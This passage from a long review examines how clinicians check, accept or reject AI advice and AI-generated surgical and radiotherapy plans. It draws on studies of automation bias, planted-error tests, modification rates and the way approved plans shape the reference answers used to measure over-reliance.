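Many answers moved towards ChatGPT's, but often the shift could have been due to chance. For example, support for limiting multi-organ operations to centres with low complication rates rose from 60.3% to 77.1% (p = 0.09). Support for less extensive surgery after a good response to drug treatment rose from 8.9% to 25.0%, a statistically significant change (p = 0.03). The largest shifts, of 22 to 29 percentage points, are hard to interpret. The paper's text describes them as views on inspecting the liver, pancreas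 and abdominal lining, but the percentages match a question about which structures surgeons can leave alone.

On one question, surgeons' opinions moved almost as far away from ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT agreed that the term "curative gastrectomy" should apply only when surgery can realistically clear the cancer, but surgeons' support for this fell from 64.4% to 47.9% (p = 0.12). Support can evidently shift by 16 percentage points without AI influence, perhaps because ten surgeons dropped out. Gęca and colleagues had no group that answered twice without seeing ChatGPT's answers, so the survey shows only possible influence. It cannot show over-reliance because the questions had no agreed right answers.

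*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a more encouraging experiment with images, in which ten chest surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without 3D models built by AI. With the models, they made 35% fewer errors in choosing the operation. This figure is the net effect of the errors the models prevented and any they caused.

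### Choosing a treatment

Many doctors follow a model's advice when it contradicts a clinical trial. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave 32 physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and asked them to choose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment. Half the physicians were internal medicine residents, and most of the others were still training as cancer or blood specialists.

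The physicians first saw the results of a simulated trial, in which patients on the red treatment always survived longer without their disease worsening. They then saw a simulated model's prediction for the individual patient, and finally learned how well the model's training data represented that patient. They chose a treatment at each step. The table shows how many changed their choice after seeing the prediction, in the six cases where the model predicted no survival benefit from red.

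| Case | Patient met the trial's entry criteria | Model trained on similar patients | Side effects, according to the model | Physicians who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Yes | Similar to the trial | 66% |
| D | Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
| G | No | Yes | Similar to the trial | 56% |
| H | No | Yes | Worse with red | 72% |
| K | No | No | Similar to the trial | 72% |
| L | No | No | Worse with blue | 31% |

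Switching was not always a mistake. A trial's result is an average, but in cases C, D, G and H the model had learned from patients like the one in question. A doctor could reasonably prefer the model's prediction in those cases, especially in G and H, where the patient would not have qualified for the trial.

Case K is more troubling. After 23 of the 32 physicians had switched treatment, they learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. Switching back to red was not clearly right, because the trial did not cover this patient either, but the prediction continued to influence physicians after they had lost the reason to trust it. In case L, nine physicians changed their choice at that point. A surgeon who learns late that a scan was outside the software's training range may likewise find it hard to disregard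 a plan already on the screen.

Doctors did much better when the advice was obviously dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician set doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for six patients with sepsis. They then saw dose recommendations that they believed came from AI. The recommendations were safe for four patients and unsafe for two.

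The physicians said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. Including the recommendations for which they asked for senior help, the figure is 92%, which leaves about six neither stopped nor referred. That is a fairly good result, but the conditions favoured the physicians. The unsafe doses were extremely high or low, whereas a wrong implant size is rarely so obvious. The physicians were also under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the system had not yet been tested prospectively.

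Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152. Some of these decisions probably reflected legitimate disagreement, since nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and the physicians' initial doses varied widely.

Physicians who rejected the AI's advice were sometimes still influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician moved from their initial dose towards the AI's dose, as a fraction of the difference between the two. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe doses were more extreme, the average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Similarly, a surgeon might reject an implant three sizes too large but still choose one that is one size too large.

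Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians, who fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. They did not look more at the AI's explanations, however, or go back to the chart and monitor to work out what was wrong. The nurse then tried to talk each physician out of one decision about an unsafe recommendation, and two junior physicians accepted advice they had planned to reject.

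### Diagnosing with planted errors

Doctors missed subtler errors in diagnostic advice more often. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

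Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half the advice in the second group was correct. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the share of correct leading diagnoses in those cases must have been about 29 percentage points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still. But spotting one error may have led some physicians to distrust correct advice on other cases, which would make 29 points an overestimate.

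The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none. It showed that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a possible remedy.

An earlier mammography experiment, published in 2023, found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

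| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half the mammograms incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Choosing between adjacent ratings on the scale can be a matter of judgement, so a wrong suggestion may be more persuasive than it would be for a clear-cut diagnosis. The researchers also chose the errors and how often they occurred, so the results do not measure the error rate of any real product.

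Explaining the AI's output may not help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors also ignore correct AI advice, and in some experiments this causes more errors than following wrong advice. The best breakdown comes from a video trial of Barrett's oesophagus, the precancerous change described earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists judged whether videos showed neoplasia. The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay. The table compares 1,034 decisions before and after the endoscopists saw the AI's output.

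| Endoscopist's decision | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong before, right after | 86 | 5 |
| Right before, wrong after | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong before and after | 154 | 79 |
| Total | 880 | 154 |

Endoscopists corrected their error on 86 of the 240 occasions (36%) when they had been wrong and the AI was right. They switched to the AI's wrong answer on 20 of the 70 occasions (29%) when they had been right. They were only slightly more likely to adopt correct advice than wrong advice, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

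The AI was wrong in 154 cases, and the endoscopists still reached the right answer in 55 of them. Their overall accuracy rose from 68.7% without AI to 74.5% with it. It would have been 85.1% if they had always agreed with the AI, but they would then have been wrong in all 154 cases.

The four experts in the study corrected 28% of their errors when the AI was right, compared with 38% for the 18 non-experts. But they gave in to wrong advice about as often as the non-experts did (28% and 29%). Their scepticism seems to have reduced the AI's benefit without protecting them from its errors, although the figure for wrong advice is based on only 18 expert decisions. When Roser and colleagues asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI, many could not give a specific reason and some said it "did not feel right".

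Some of the changes may have had little to do with the AI, because the endoscopists watched the same videos twice without a break of days or weeks and could have noticed something new the second time. However, the changes were related to how steadily the overlay appeared. It stayed on screen for more than three seconds in 82.2% of successful corrections, but in only 37.5% of changes from right to wrong. The overlay may have flickered because the image was difficult for the software to analyse.

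In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians questioned the model themselves rather than being given a finished answer to approve, so the lack of a clear benefit may reflect how they questioned it as well as how far they believed it.

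Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better overall than AI alone. This undermines the assumption that a human check always makes a decision more accurate. A surgeon's approval can still be worthwhile, because the surgeon may know of something the software's data doesn't include, such as an injury since the scan.

### Why 0.2% and 78% can describe the same trial

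*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments. Eight pathologists examined tissue from 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, giving 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. In one of the four tasks, they decided whether tissue was cancerous from frozen sections, which surgeons rely on during an operation. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, and all eight improved.

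The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, a pathologist who had been right without AI adopted its wrong answer. These 12 cases are only 0.2% of all AI-assisted diagnoses, but that percentage understates automation bias because it includes the 5,144 diagnoses in which there was no wrong answer to adopt.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
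|---|---|---|
| Pathologists misled, out of all diagnoses | 12 ÷ 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Pathologists misled, out of diagnoses where the AI was wrong | 12 ÷ 120 | 10% |
| Pathologists misled, out of diagnoses where the AI was wrong and they had been right | 12 ÷ 39 at most | At least 31% |
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's error, out of diagnoses where the AI was wrong | 93 ÷ 120 | 78% |

The third row is an estimate, because the published counts do not show exactly how many of the 120 the pathologists had got right without AI. That number was at most 39. The estimate is close to the 29% in the Barrett's trial, even though the rates over all cases were very different (0.2% and 1.9%).

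The last row includes 81 diagnoses that the pathologist had also got wrong without AI. The AI did not cause those errors, so Guo and colleagues reasonably leave them out of their measure of harm. They still count when judging approval as a safeguard, because a patient whose surgeon approves a bad plan gets that plan whether or not the surgeon would have made the same mistake alone. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 cases in which the AI was wrong.

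A rate measured over all cases also depends on how often the software is wrong. If the AI had been wrong ten times as often and the pathologists had responded in the same way, the 0.2% rate would have been about 2%. A low overall rate from a trial with good images is therefore weak evidence of what the rate would be in a hospital whose images cause more errors.

Automation bias can also look worse when it is reported as a share of errors rather than of all decisions. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases of possible injury to a knee ligament. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors. Only 3.6% of decisions were still wrong, so automation bias accounted for errors in about 1.6% of all decisions.

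Under-reliance was the larger problem in the pathology trial too. The AI was right in 97.7% of diagnoses, but the pathologists using it were right in 91.7%. They made roughly 340 errors when the AI had shown them the correct answer, while it misled them in 12 cases.

### When does AI help become harmful?

Whether AI makes decisions more accurate overall depends on three quantities:

- *e* is the AI's error rate, the share of all cases in which its advice is wrong.
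- *g* is the share of correct-advice cases in which the advice repairs a doctor's error.
- *h* is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the advice misleads a doctor who would have been right.

The AI is right in a share 1 − e of cases, so it repairs errors in (1 − e)g of all cases. It is wrong in a share e, so it misleads correct doctors in eh of all cases. The net change in accuracy is the difference:

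net change = (1 − e)g − eh

Suppose g is 10% and h is 50%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, it repairs an error in 95 of every 1,000 cases and causes one in 25, a gain of seven percentage points. If it is wrong in 25%, it repairs 75 and causes 125, a loss of five points. Help turns to harm where the two amounts are equal:

e = g ÷ (g + h) = 10 ÷ 60 = 16.7%

In the Barrett's trial, g was 86 ÷ 880 and h was 20 ÷ 154. In the pathology trial, g was about 477 ÷ 5,144 and h was 12 ÷ 120.

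| | Barrett's trial | Pathology trial | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 14.9% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Errors repaired when AI is right (g) | 9.8% | 9.3% | 10% |
| Correct doctors misled when AI is wrong (h) | 13.0% | 10.0% | 50% |
| Net change from the formula, in points | +6.4 | +8.8 | +7.0 |
| Net change measured, in points | +5.8 | +8.5 | – |
| Error rate at which help turns to harm | 43% | 48% | 16.7% |

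The formula slightly overestimates the benefit in both trials because it leaves out doctors who go wrong despite correct advice, as happened 11 times in the Barrett's trial. It also omits the few who correct themselves despite wrong advice.

An h of 50% is much higher than in either trial, but the mammography experiment suggests that it is possible. When every doctor in a study sees advice, accuracy is g + h higher in cases with correct advice than in cases with wrong advice, provided the two sets of cases are equally difficult. This gap was 59.9 points for the inexperienced radiologists. If correct suggestions repaired errors in 10% of cases, h was about 50%, and the suggestions would have done more harm than good if more than about 17% of them were wrong. In the experiment, 12 of the 50 suggestions (24%) were wrong. For the most experienced group, the threshold would have been about 27%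 with the same g.

The values of g and h also depend on how often the doctors are right without AI. A doctor who is nearly always right makes few errors for the software to correct, so g is small and even fairly accurate software can do more harm than good. The same software may help a junior surgeon.

The formula counts every error equally, but surgical errors differ in severity. An implant one size too large may add a few minutes to an operation, while dividing the wrong artery can cause the patient to lose part of a lung. A program that corrected ten sizing errors for every artery it mislabelled would raise accuracy but could still be unsafe.

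### How poor images raise the error rate unnoticed

A hospital usually knows e only from published tests, which tend to use good images. Jong and colleagues tested the retrained Barrett's system at three levels of image quality, and their results show how relying on tests with good images can mislead. If half the patients have neoplasia, e is the average of the system's miss rate and false-alarm rate. The table uses g = 10% and h = 50%, as in the worked example.

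| Image quality | AI error rate (e) | Net change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15.5% | +0.7 |
| Moderate | 14.5% | +1.3 |
| Low | 22.5% | −3.5 |

With these values, a program that helps slightly on good images does harm on poor ones. With the g and h measured by Roser and colleagues, it would still help on the poor images by about 4.7 points. A program can therefore help on worse images if doctors resist its wrong advice, but nobody has measured g and h on poor images. Roser and colleagues excluded videos with insufficient visibility, and the surgeons in Leon and colleagues' study had no images.

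An average across all patients can hide harm to some of them. Suppose planning software is wrong on 5% of scans made with the right reconstruction kernel and 40% of those made with the wrong one, and that one scan in ten has the wrong kernel. The overall error rate is then 8.5%. With the same g and h, an audit of all patients would show that the software raised accuracy by 4.9 points, even though it lowered accuracy by 14 points among patients scanned with the wrong kernel.

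The surgeon may have no sign of this at the time, because the plan looks the same on screen whichever kernel the radiographer chose. The surgeon may also have come to trust the software after years of good plans from standard scans.

Error rates can rise even when the images are good, because patients in practice differ from those in the test set. Guo and colleagues also used their software to predict from tumour tissue whether a lung cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Its AUC was 0.975 on stored cases from the hospital but 0.849 on consecutive new patients. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of the 300 new patients whose lymph nodes were clear, often because the tumour looked aggressive.

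Poor images affect the doctor as well as the AI. Without AI, a doctor makes more errors on a blurred image, so correct advice can fix more of them, but the doctor is also less able to tell when the advice is wrong. Sometimes the doctor and the AI both miss something because the image doesn't show it, as can happen with a liver scan without contrast. The formula does not count the resulting error as harm from AI, because the doctor would have made it without the AI.

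## How much do surgeons check and change AI plans?

The share of plans that surgeons change (the modification rate) ranges from 0% to 91% in published studies, but neither extreme shows how carefully surgeons checked the plans. The surgical figures come from records of joint and spine operations, which show what surgeons changed but rarely whether the plan was wrong. The studies that planted errors to test whether reviewers caught them were done in radiotherapy.

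### Knee plans and their corrections

The 91% comes from knee plans made without AI. Implant manufacturers supply a default plan, which a program generates from the scan using fixed rules. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a study by Okada and colleagues in which the surgeon had to change 41 of 45 default plans (91.1%). They also cite a study of 50 cases by Pietsch and colleagues, in which the surgeon took eight minutes on average to correct a plan. Pietsch and colleagues concluded that surgeons should not accept the default blindly, because they would then have to make significantly more changes during the operation.

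Lambrechts and colleagues built their surgeon-specific models to reduce this work. They tested the models on 1,465 cases kept out of training, counting the steps between each plan and the one the surgeon had approved. A step was half a millimetre, half a degree or one implant size. The default plans were an average of 7.13 steps away and the AI plans 3.76, a fall of 47%. The paper reports 39.7%, apparently because it averages each surgeon's percentage reduction. The *Corrigendum* (Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues, 2022) added a citation and an acknowledgement but changed none of the figures.

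No surgeon reviewed an AI plan in that study. The researchers calculated the corrections from plans that surgeons had already approved, so the result does not show what surgeons would do with an AI plan or how much time they would save. Two of the four authors worked for Materialise, which had a commercial interest in plans that need less correction.

In a smaller test, a surgeon did review AI plans. Lambrechts, Ganapathi and Wirix-Speetjens (2020), in *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence based Preoperative Plans for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, trained a model on 90 of Ganapathi's cases. Ganapathi then scored three unlabelled plans for each of 20 other patients: the default, the AI plan and the plan he had approved before the study. A score of 5 meant the plan needed no corrections. The default plans averaged 2.9, the AI plans 4.5 and his approved plans 4.8.

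The individual scores are more informative about checking than the averages. None of the default plans scored 5, and nine of the 20 AI plans scored below 5, as did four of the plans that Ganapathi had himself approved. With one surgeon and 20 patients, this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a surgeon may want to adjust about a fifth of sound plans when reviewing them on a different day.

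### A hip series with a modification rate of 0%

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty*, report the lowest rate of changes. One senior surgeon in Ningde, China, used a program called AIJOINT to plan the replacement of 95 hips damaged by abnormal development or an old infection. The surgeon reviewed the segmentation and plan for each patient and could have edited them, but accepted all 95 without changes.

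The surgeon still confirmed each final plan, and could depart from it during the operation because of poor bone, bone defects, tight soft tissue or difficulty reaching the joint. Going by the published percentages, the implanted socket cup differed in size from the plan in 36 of the 95 hips and the stem in 34. In 15 hips, the cup differed by more than one size.

The surgeon therefore changed an implant size in at least 38% of the operations, and in as many as 74% if no patient had both the cup and stem sizes changed. The 0% covers only changes made before surgery, while the 3.6% that Cebrián-Carretero and colleagues reported from Madrid covers only changes made during surgery, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

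The size changes may not all reflect faults in the 36 plans, because a CT-based plan cannot predict how tight the scar tissue around an old infection will be. Some of the plans may have contained errors that the surgeon could have found on the screen, but the series had no independent plans for comparison that would identify them.

### Spinal screws

Surgeons hold vertebrae together with screws driven through the pedicles, narrow bridges of bone beside the spinal canal. A screw may hold poorly if it is too thin, or can break through the bone next to a nerve if it is too thick. *Agreement Between Automated Pedicle Screw Planning and Surgeon-Selected Implant Dimensions* covers 103 patients at a German hospital. The software's proposed plan was archived before the surgeon could change it, and the surgeon's revised plan was saved separately.

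The implanted screws were on average 0.75 mm thicker than the software had proposed. Their average length was nearly the same as proposed, but individual screws varied widely, with most between 12 mm shorter and 12 mm longer. The study does not report what share of plans surgeons changed, but the median difference in diameter was 1.0 mm, so they must have used a different diameter for at least half of the 351 pairs of screws.

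According to the study, the software may round down to keep a safety margin, while surgeons accept a tighter fit for a firmer hold. If so, many of the changes reflected a different judgement about the same anatomy. Postoperative scans of 102 patients showed one screw that had breached a pedicle, and no patient needed a screw replaced. These are too few events to tell whether the changes made the operations safer.

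Another program, in contrast, chose thicker screws than surgeons did. *Performance evaluation of an AI-based preoperative planning software application* compared its choices with 208 screws that surgeons had placed freehand. The software's screws averaged 7.39 mm in diameter and the surgeons' 6.1 mm. A surgeon with the same habits would switch to thicker screws when reviewing one program's plans and thinner screws when reviewing the other's, so a hospital's modification rate could change just because it switched suppliers.

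### Planted errors in radiotherapy

In radiotherapy, software outlines the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, then calculates the beams. A radiation oncologist reviews the outlines, called contours, and a medical physicist usually checks the finished plan before treatment. In three studies, researchers planted errors in plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automated system that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is developing for clinics with few resources.

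In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) gave physicists ten plans each, five of which contained a serious error such as treatment of the wrong side. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested three earlier approval steps. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) had five physicists review 20 prostate plans, five of which were made from wrong entries.

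| Study | Reviewers | What they reviewed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nealon and colleagues, 2022 | 8 physicists | Finished plans | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Nealon and colleagues, 2022 | 8 physics residents | Finished plans | 21 of 40 (53%) |
| Nealon and colleagues, 2023 | 4 oncology residents | Prescription forms | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Nealon and colleagues, 2023 | 5 radiation therapists | CT scans | 13 of 15 (87%) |
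| Nealon and colleagues, 2023 | Physicists | Contours with slices missing | None |
| Court and colleagues | 5 physicists | Safety margins | 12 of 20 (60%) |

The physicists in the 2022 study caught 88% of the errors in a second set of plans using a checklist, but they had also had practice by then. Without the checklist, they noticed a dose that was too high or too low only a quarter of the time. Most participants spent less than 30 minutes on each plan.

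Every physicist missed the gap that the researchers had made by deleting ten slices from the outline of a target, although anyone scrolling through the images could see it. This result needs some qualification. One physicist had caught half the errors in a first version of the test, which the researchers stopped because of a software bug and restarted with five patients and one error. The physicists also said that they were not used to being responsible for contours and that the report they had to read was too long.

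Margins were also hard to check. Radiotherapy plans add this border around the target to allow for movement, and the hospital's rule for the prostate was 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere. Four plans wrongly used 3 mm all round. Two of the five physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but also objected to 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. Checking a margin meant measuring a three-dimensional border by hand, or redrawing it in a second program that produced slightly different borders.

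The plans with narrow margins also looked satisfactory, because the dose covered the target that the software had been given. It fell short only when Court and colleagues measured it against the correct, larger target. A surgical plan can have the same fault, since an implant can fit a bone model perfectly even when the model is wrong.

Wrong prescriptions were easier to spot, and no physicist objected to a correct one. The paper reports a detection rate of 80%, but four of the five physicists caught the errors in the first round and three in the second, which suggests a rate nearer 70%.

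These results do not show that automation made reviewers worse. Nealon and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which physicists' checks caught 63% and 67% of errors. The errors Court and colleagues planted were also human data-entry mistakes, and the AI had followed its instructions correctly. The tests may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because half of the plans in the 2022 study were faulty, and reviewers who keep finding errors have good reason to keep looking.

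One of those earlier studies also found that physicists' checks, reviews by other staff and beam measurements together caught 97% of errors. In the hip series, the surgeon who approved each plan also carried it out.

### Corrections that leave most of the error

A reviewer can notice a fault, change the plan and still leave most of the fault in place. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) measured this at a hospital in Essen in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so software redraws the target at each treatment session, partly from AI outlines of the bladder and rectum. Thirteen physicians corrected target outlines for ten sessions, each time starting from a different algorithm's version without knowing which algorithm had drawn it.

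The researchers chose small stretches of outline where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm, close to landmarks that showed the true position. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89.4%), the outline that started further from the true position also ended further from it after physicians made their corrections. Physicians usually made larger changes to the worse outline, but on average about 70% of the original error remained.

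The most effective physician removed 57% of the error and the least effective removed none. Physicians with more than two years' contouring experience did somewhat better than newer ones. The stretches were deliberately difficult and typically made up only 1.4% of the target's volume, so the effect on the whole treatment was much smaller. But each of these edits would count as a modification in a hospital's records.

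One likely explanation is that physicians anchored on the starting outline. They may also have seen the remaining error and judged it acceptable. They had at most 100 minutes for ten cases, and a safety margin around the target would compensate for some of that error.

### Why a modification rate does not measure oversight

Three quantities determine how often reviewers change plans:

- *e* is the share of plans that are faulty.
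- *d* is the share of faulty plans in which the reviewer catches the fault.
- *f* is the share of sound plans that the reviewer changes by preference.

Reviewers catch and change *ed* of all plans because of a fault, and change (1 − *e*)*f* by preference. The observed rate is the sum:

modification rate = ed + (1 − e)f

A hospital normally knows only the total. The table shows what different combinations would produce in 1,000 plans if 5% of them were faulty.

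| Faults caught (d) | Sound plans changed (f) | Changed for a fault | Changed by preference | Faulty plans approved | Modification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 10 | 5.9% |
| 0% | 6.2% | 0 | 59 | 50 | 5.9% |
| 100% | 0.9% | 50 | 9 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 80% | 30% | 40 | 285 | 10 | 32.5% |
| 0% | 2% | 0 | 19 | 50 | 1.9% |

The first three hospitals have the same modification rate, although one catches every fault and another catches none. The fourth changes more than five times as many plans as the first but catches the same number of faults.

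Among the real reviewers who checked margins, too, more objections did not necessarily mean more errors caught. One objected to 18 of the 20 plans and another to ten, but both caught all four errors. The first reviewer's eight extra objections were all to sound plans.

Better software makes the modification rate even harder to interpret. The models that Lambrechts and colleagues built learn each surgeon's preferences, so they should reduce *f*. Suppose *f* falls from 30% to 2% while surgeons still catch 80% of faults. The modification rate drops from 32.5% to 5.9%, although oversight is as good as before. If the surgeons then stop checking altogether, the rate drops only four more points, to 1.9%, so the loss of oversight lowers the rate much less than the harmless change in software did.

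A rate of exactly zero is more informative than most because both parts of the sum must be zero, so either there were no faults or the reviewer caught none. If AIJOINT produced faulty plans for 5% of hips like these, the chance that none of the 95 plans was faulty would be less than 1%. But nobody has measured its actual fault rate in such hips, so the 0% could still reflect good software.

The harm that poor checking does to patients also depends on *e*. Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI-based auto-segmentation algorithm*, found extremely low rates of gross failure when a program outlined healthy organs in the head and neck. They suggest that experts may soon not need to inspect every outline if accurate automatic checks are in place. If one plan in 1,000 were faulty, even a reviewer who caught nothing would let through only one faulty plan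 in 1,000. But gross failures are the easiest to notice, and a low rate of them is weak evidence that smaller errors, such as a misplaced landmark, are also rare.

The formula overstates reviewers' performance in one respect, because it counts each fault as either caught or missed, whereas the physicians in Essen mostly caught only part of a fault.

### When approved plans become the right answers

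Developers often use approved plans to train and test software. This is reasonable for matters of preference, such as how straight to make a leg, where the surgeon's choice is the best available answer. It causes problems when the plan contains a measurement error.

If software regularly proposes an implant one size too large for a certain shape of bone and surgeons approve it, the hospital's records will list the larger size as correct. The next version of the software, trained on those records, will repeat the error, and a test against the same records will count it as correct. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review, warns that departures from guidelines in one institution's contours can spread to other institutions in this way.

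Such a test can mislead by making software look more accurate at hospitals that catch fewer faults. The software agrees with the approved plan whenever the surgeon leaves its plan unchanged, so its measured accuracy is 100% minus the modification rate. If 5% of plans are faulty and *f* is 2%, the formula gives a measured accuracy of 94.1% at a hospital that catches 80% of faults and 98.1% at one that catches none.

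The knee data have some of this problem. Each of the 5,409 approved plans began as a manufacturer's default, so any error in the default that the surgeon overlooked was treated as correct. Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the approved plans limits their models. They propose excluding cases in which the patient had a poor result or the surgeon departed greatly from the plan during surgery, and asking surgeons to plan the same case several times.

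Agreement between clinicians does not solve the problem if they have all seen the same AI output. In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists outlined the prostate by hand and, two months later, corrected AI outlines for the same patients. A panel of three specialists drew the reference outlines. The table gives the Dice scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

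| Comparison for the prostate | Drawn by hand | AI outline, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| First oncologist against second | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| First oncologist against the panel | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist against the panel | 0.83 | 0.80 |

When the two oncologists started from the AI outline, their outlines were more alike, but both were further from the panel's. The uncorrected AI outlines scored 0.74, so the corrections helped, but the corrected outlines were still worse than the ones the oncologists drew themselves. For the bladder, the corrected outlines were as good as the manual ones or better. Arjmandi and colleagues point out that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted outlines they judged good enough. The differences could still affect treatment. When the team applied a plan made for the panel's outlines to the corrected ones, part of the target received too little radiation,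 and the same happened with the outlines drawn by hand. The plans all met the hospital's dose limits only after the team made a new one for each set of outlines.

An experiment published in November 2026 shows how measured over-reliance depends on the choice of reference. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, 28 days apart. The AI had learned from labels in the same public collection as the X-rays. Marked against those labels, the students were right 60.4% of the time without AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain.

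A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. They judged 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it. In the main analysis, this difference could be due to chance. Most of the original gain had come from the borderline X-rays, where the AI had shifted students' answers towards the collection's label.

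On those 27 X-rays, 11.4% of the students' decisions counted as over-reliance under the original labels, but only 7.8% of the same decisions did under the panel's grades. The panel had found arthritis in five X-rays labelled healthy. The AI had also found it in three of them, so students who correctly agreed with the AI had been marked as over-reliant. The AI had missed it in the other two, and 51 decisions to accept its wrong answer had been marked as correct.

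Decisions like those 51 worry hospitals because a test against the original labels would never reveal them. However, the experiment is limited because the students had no medical training. The three graders also agreed with one another only slightly, so the panel's grades may be no closer to the truth than the original labels. Baltay and colleagues showed that a measure of over-reliance depends on the reference. They did not show that the AI had inherited its errors from the labels, and they found no sign that the two shared a bias in this set of images.

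### Measuring oversight directly

To find out how well surgeons check plans, a hospital needs to know which plans were faulty. Asking experts whether a plan is acceptable is a poor substitute. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) note in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* that "clinically acceptable" has no agreed definition and that researchers rate it subjectively, on scales of three, four or five points.

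Planting errors gives the most direct estimate of *d*. A hospital could add altered plans from past patients to the approval queue and withdraw them before anyone could use them. The errors should resemble those the software makes, such as a missing vein or an implant one size too large, because a surgeon who catches a plan for the wrong leg may still miss an error in a vein. The hospital should also count objections to sound plans, because otherwise a surgeon who rejected every plan would get a perfect score.

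Such a test needs many errors to give a precise estimate. If a surgeon catches 16 of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Waiting for natural faults would take far longer. At a fault rate of 5%, it would take about 400 plans to produce 20 faults, and somebody would still have to identify them.

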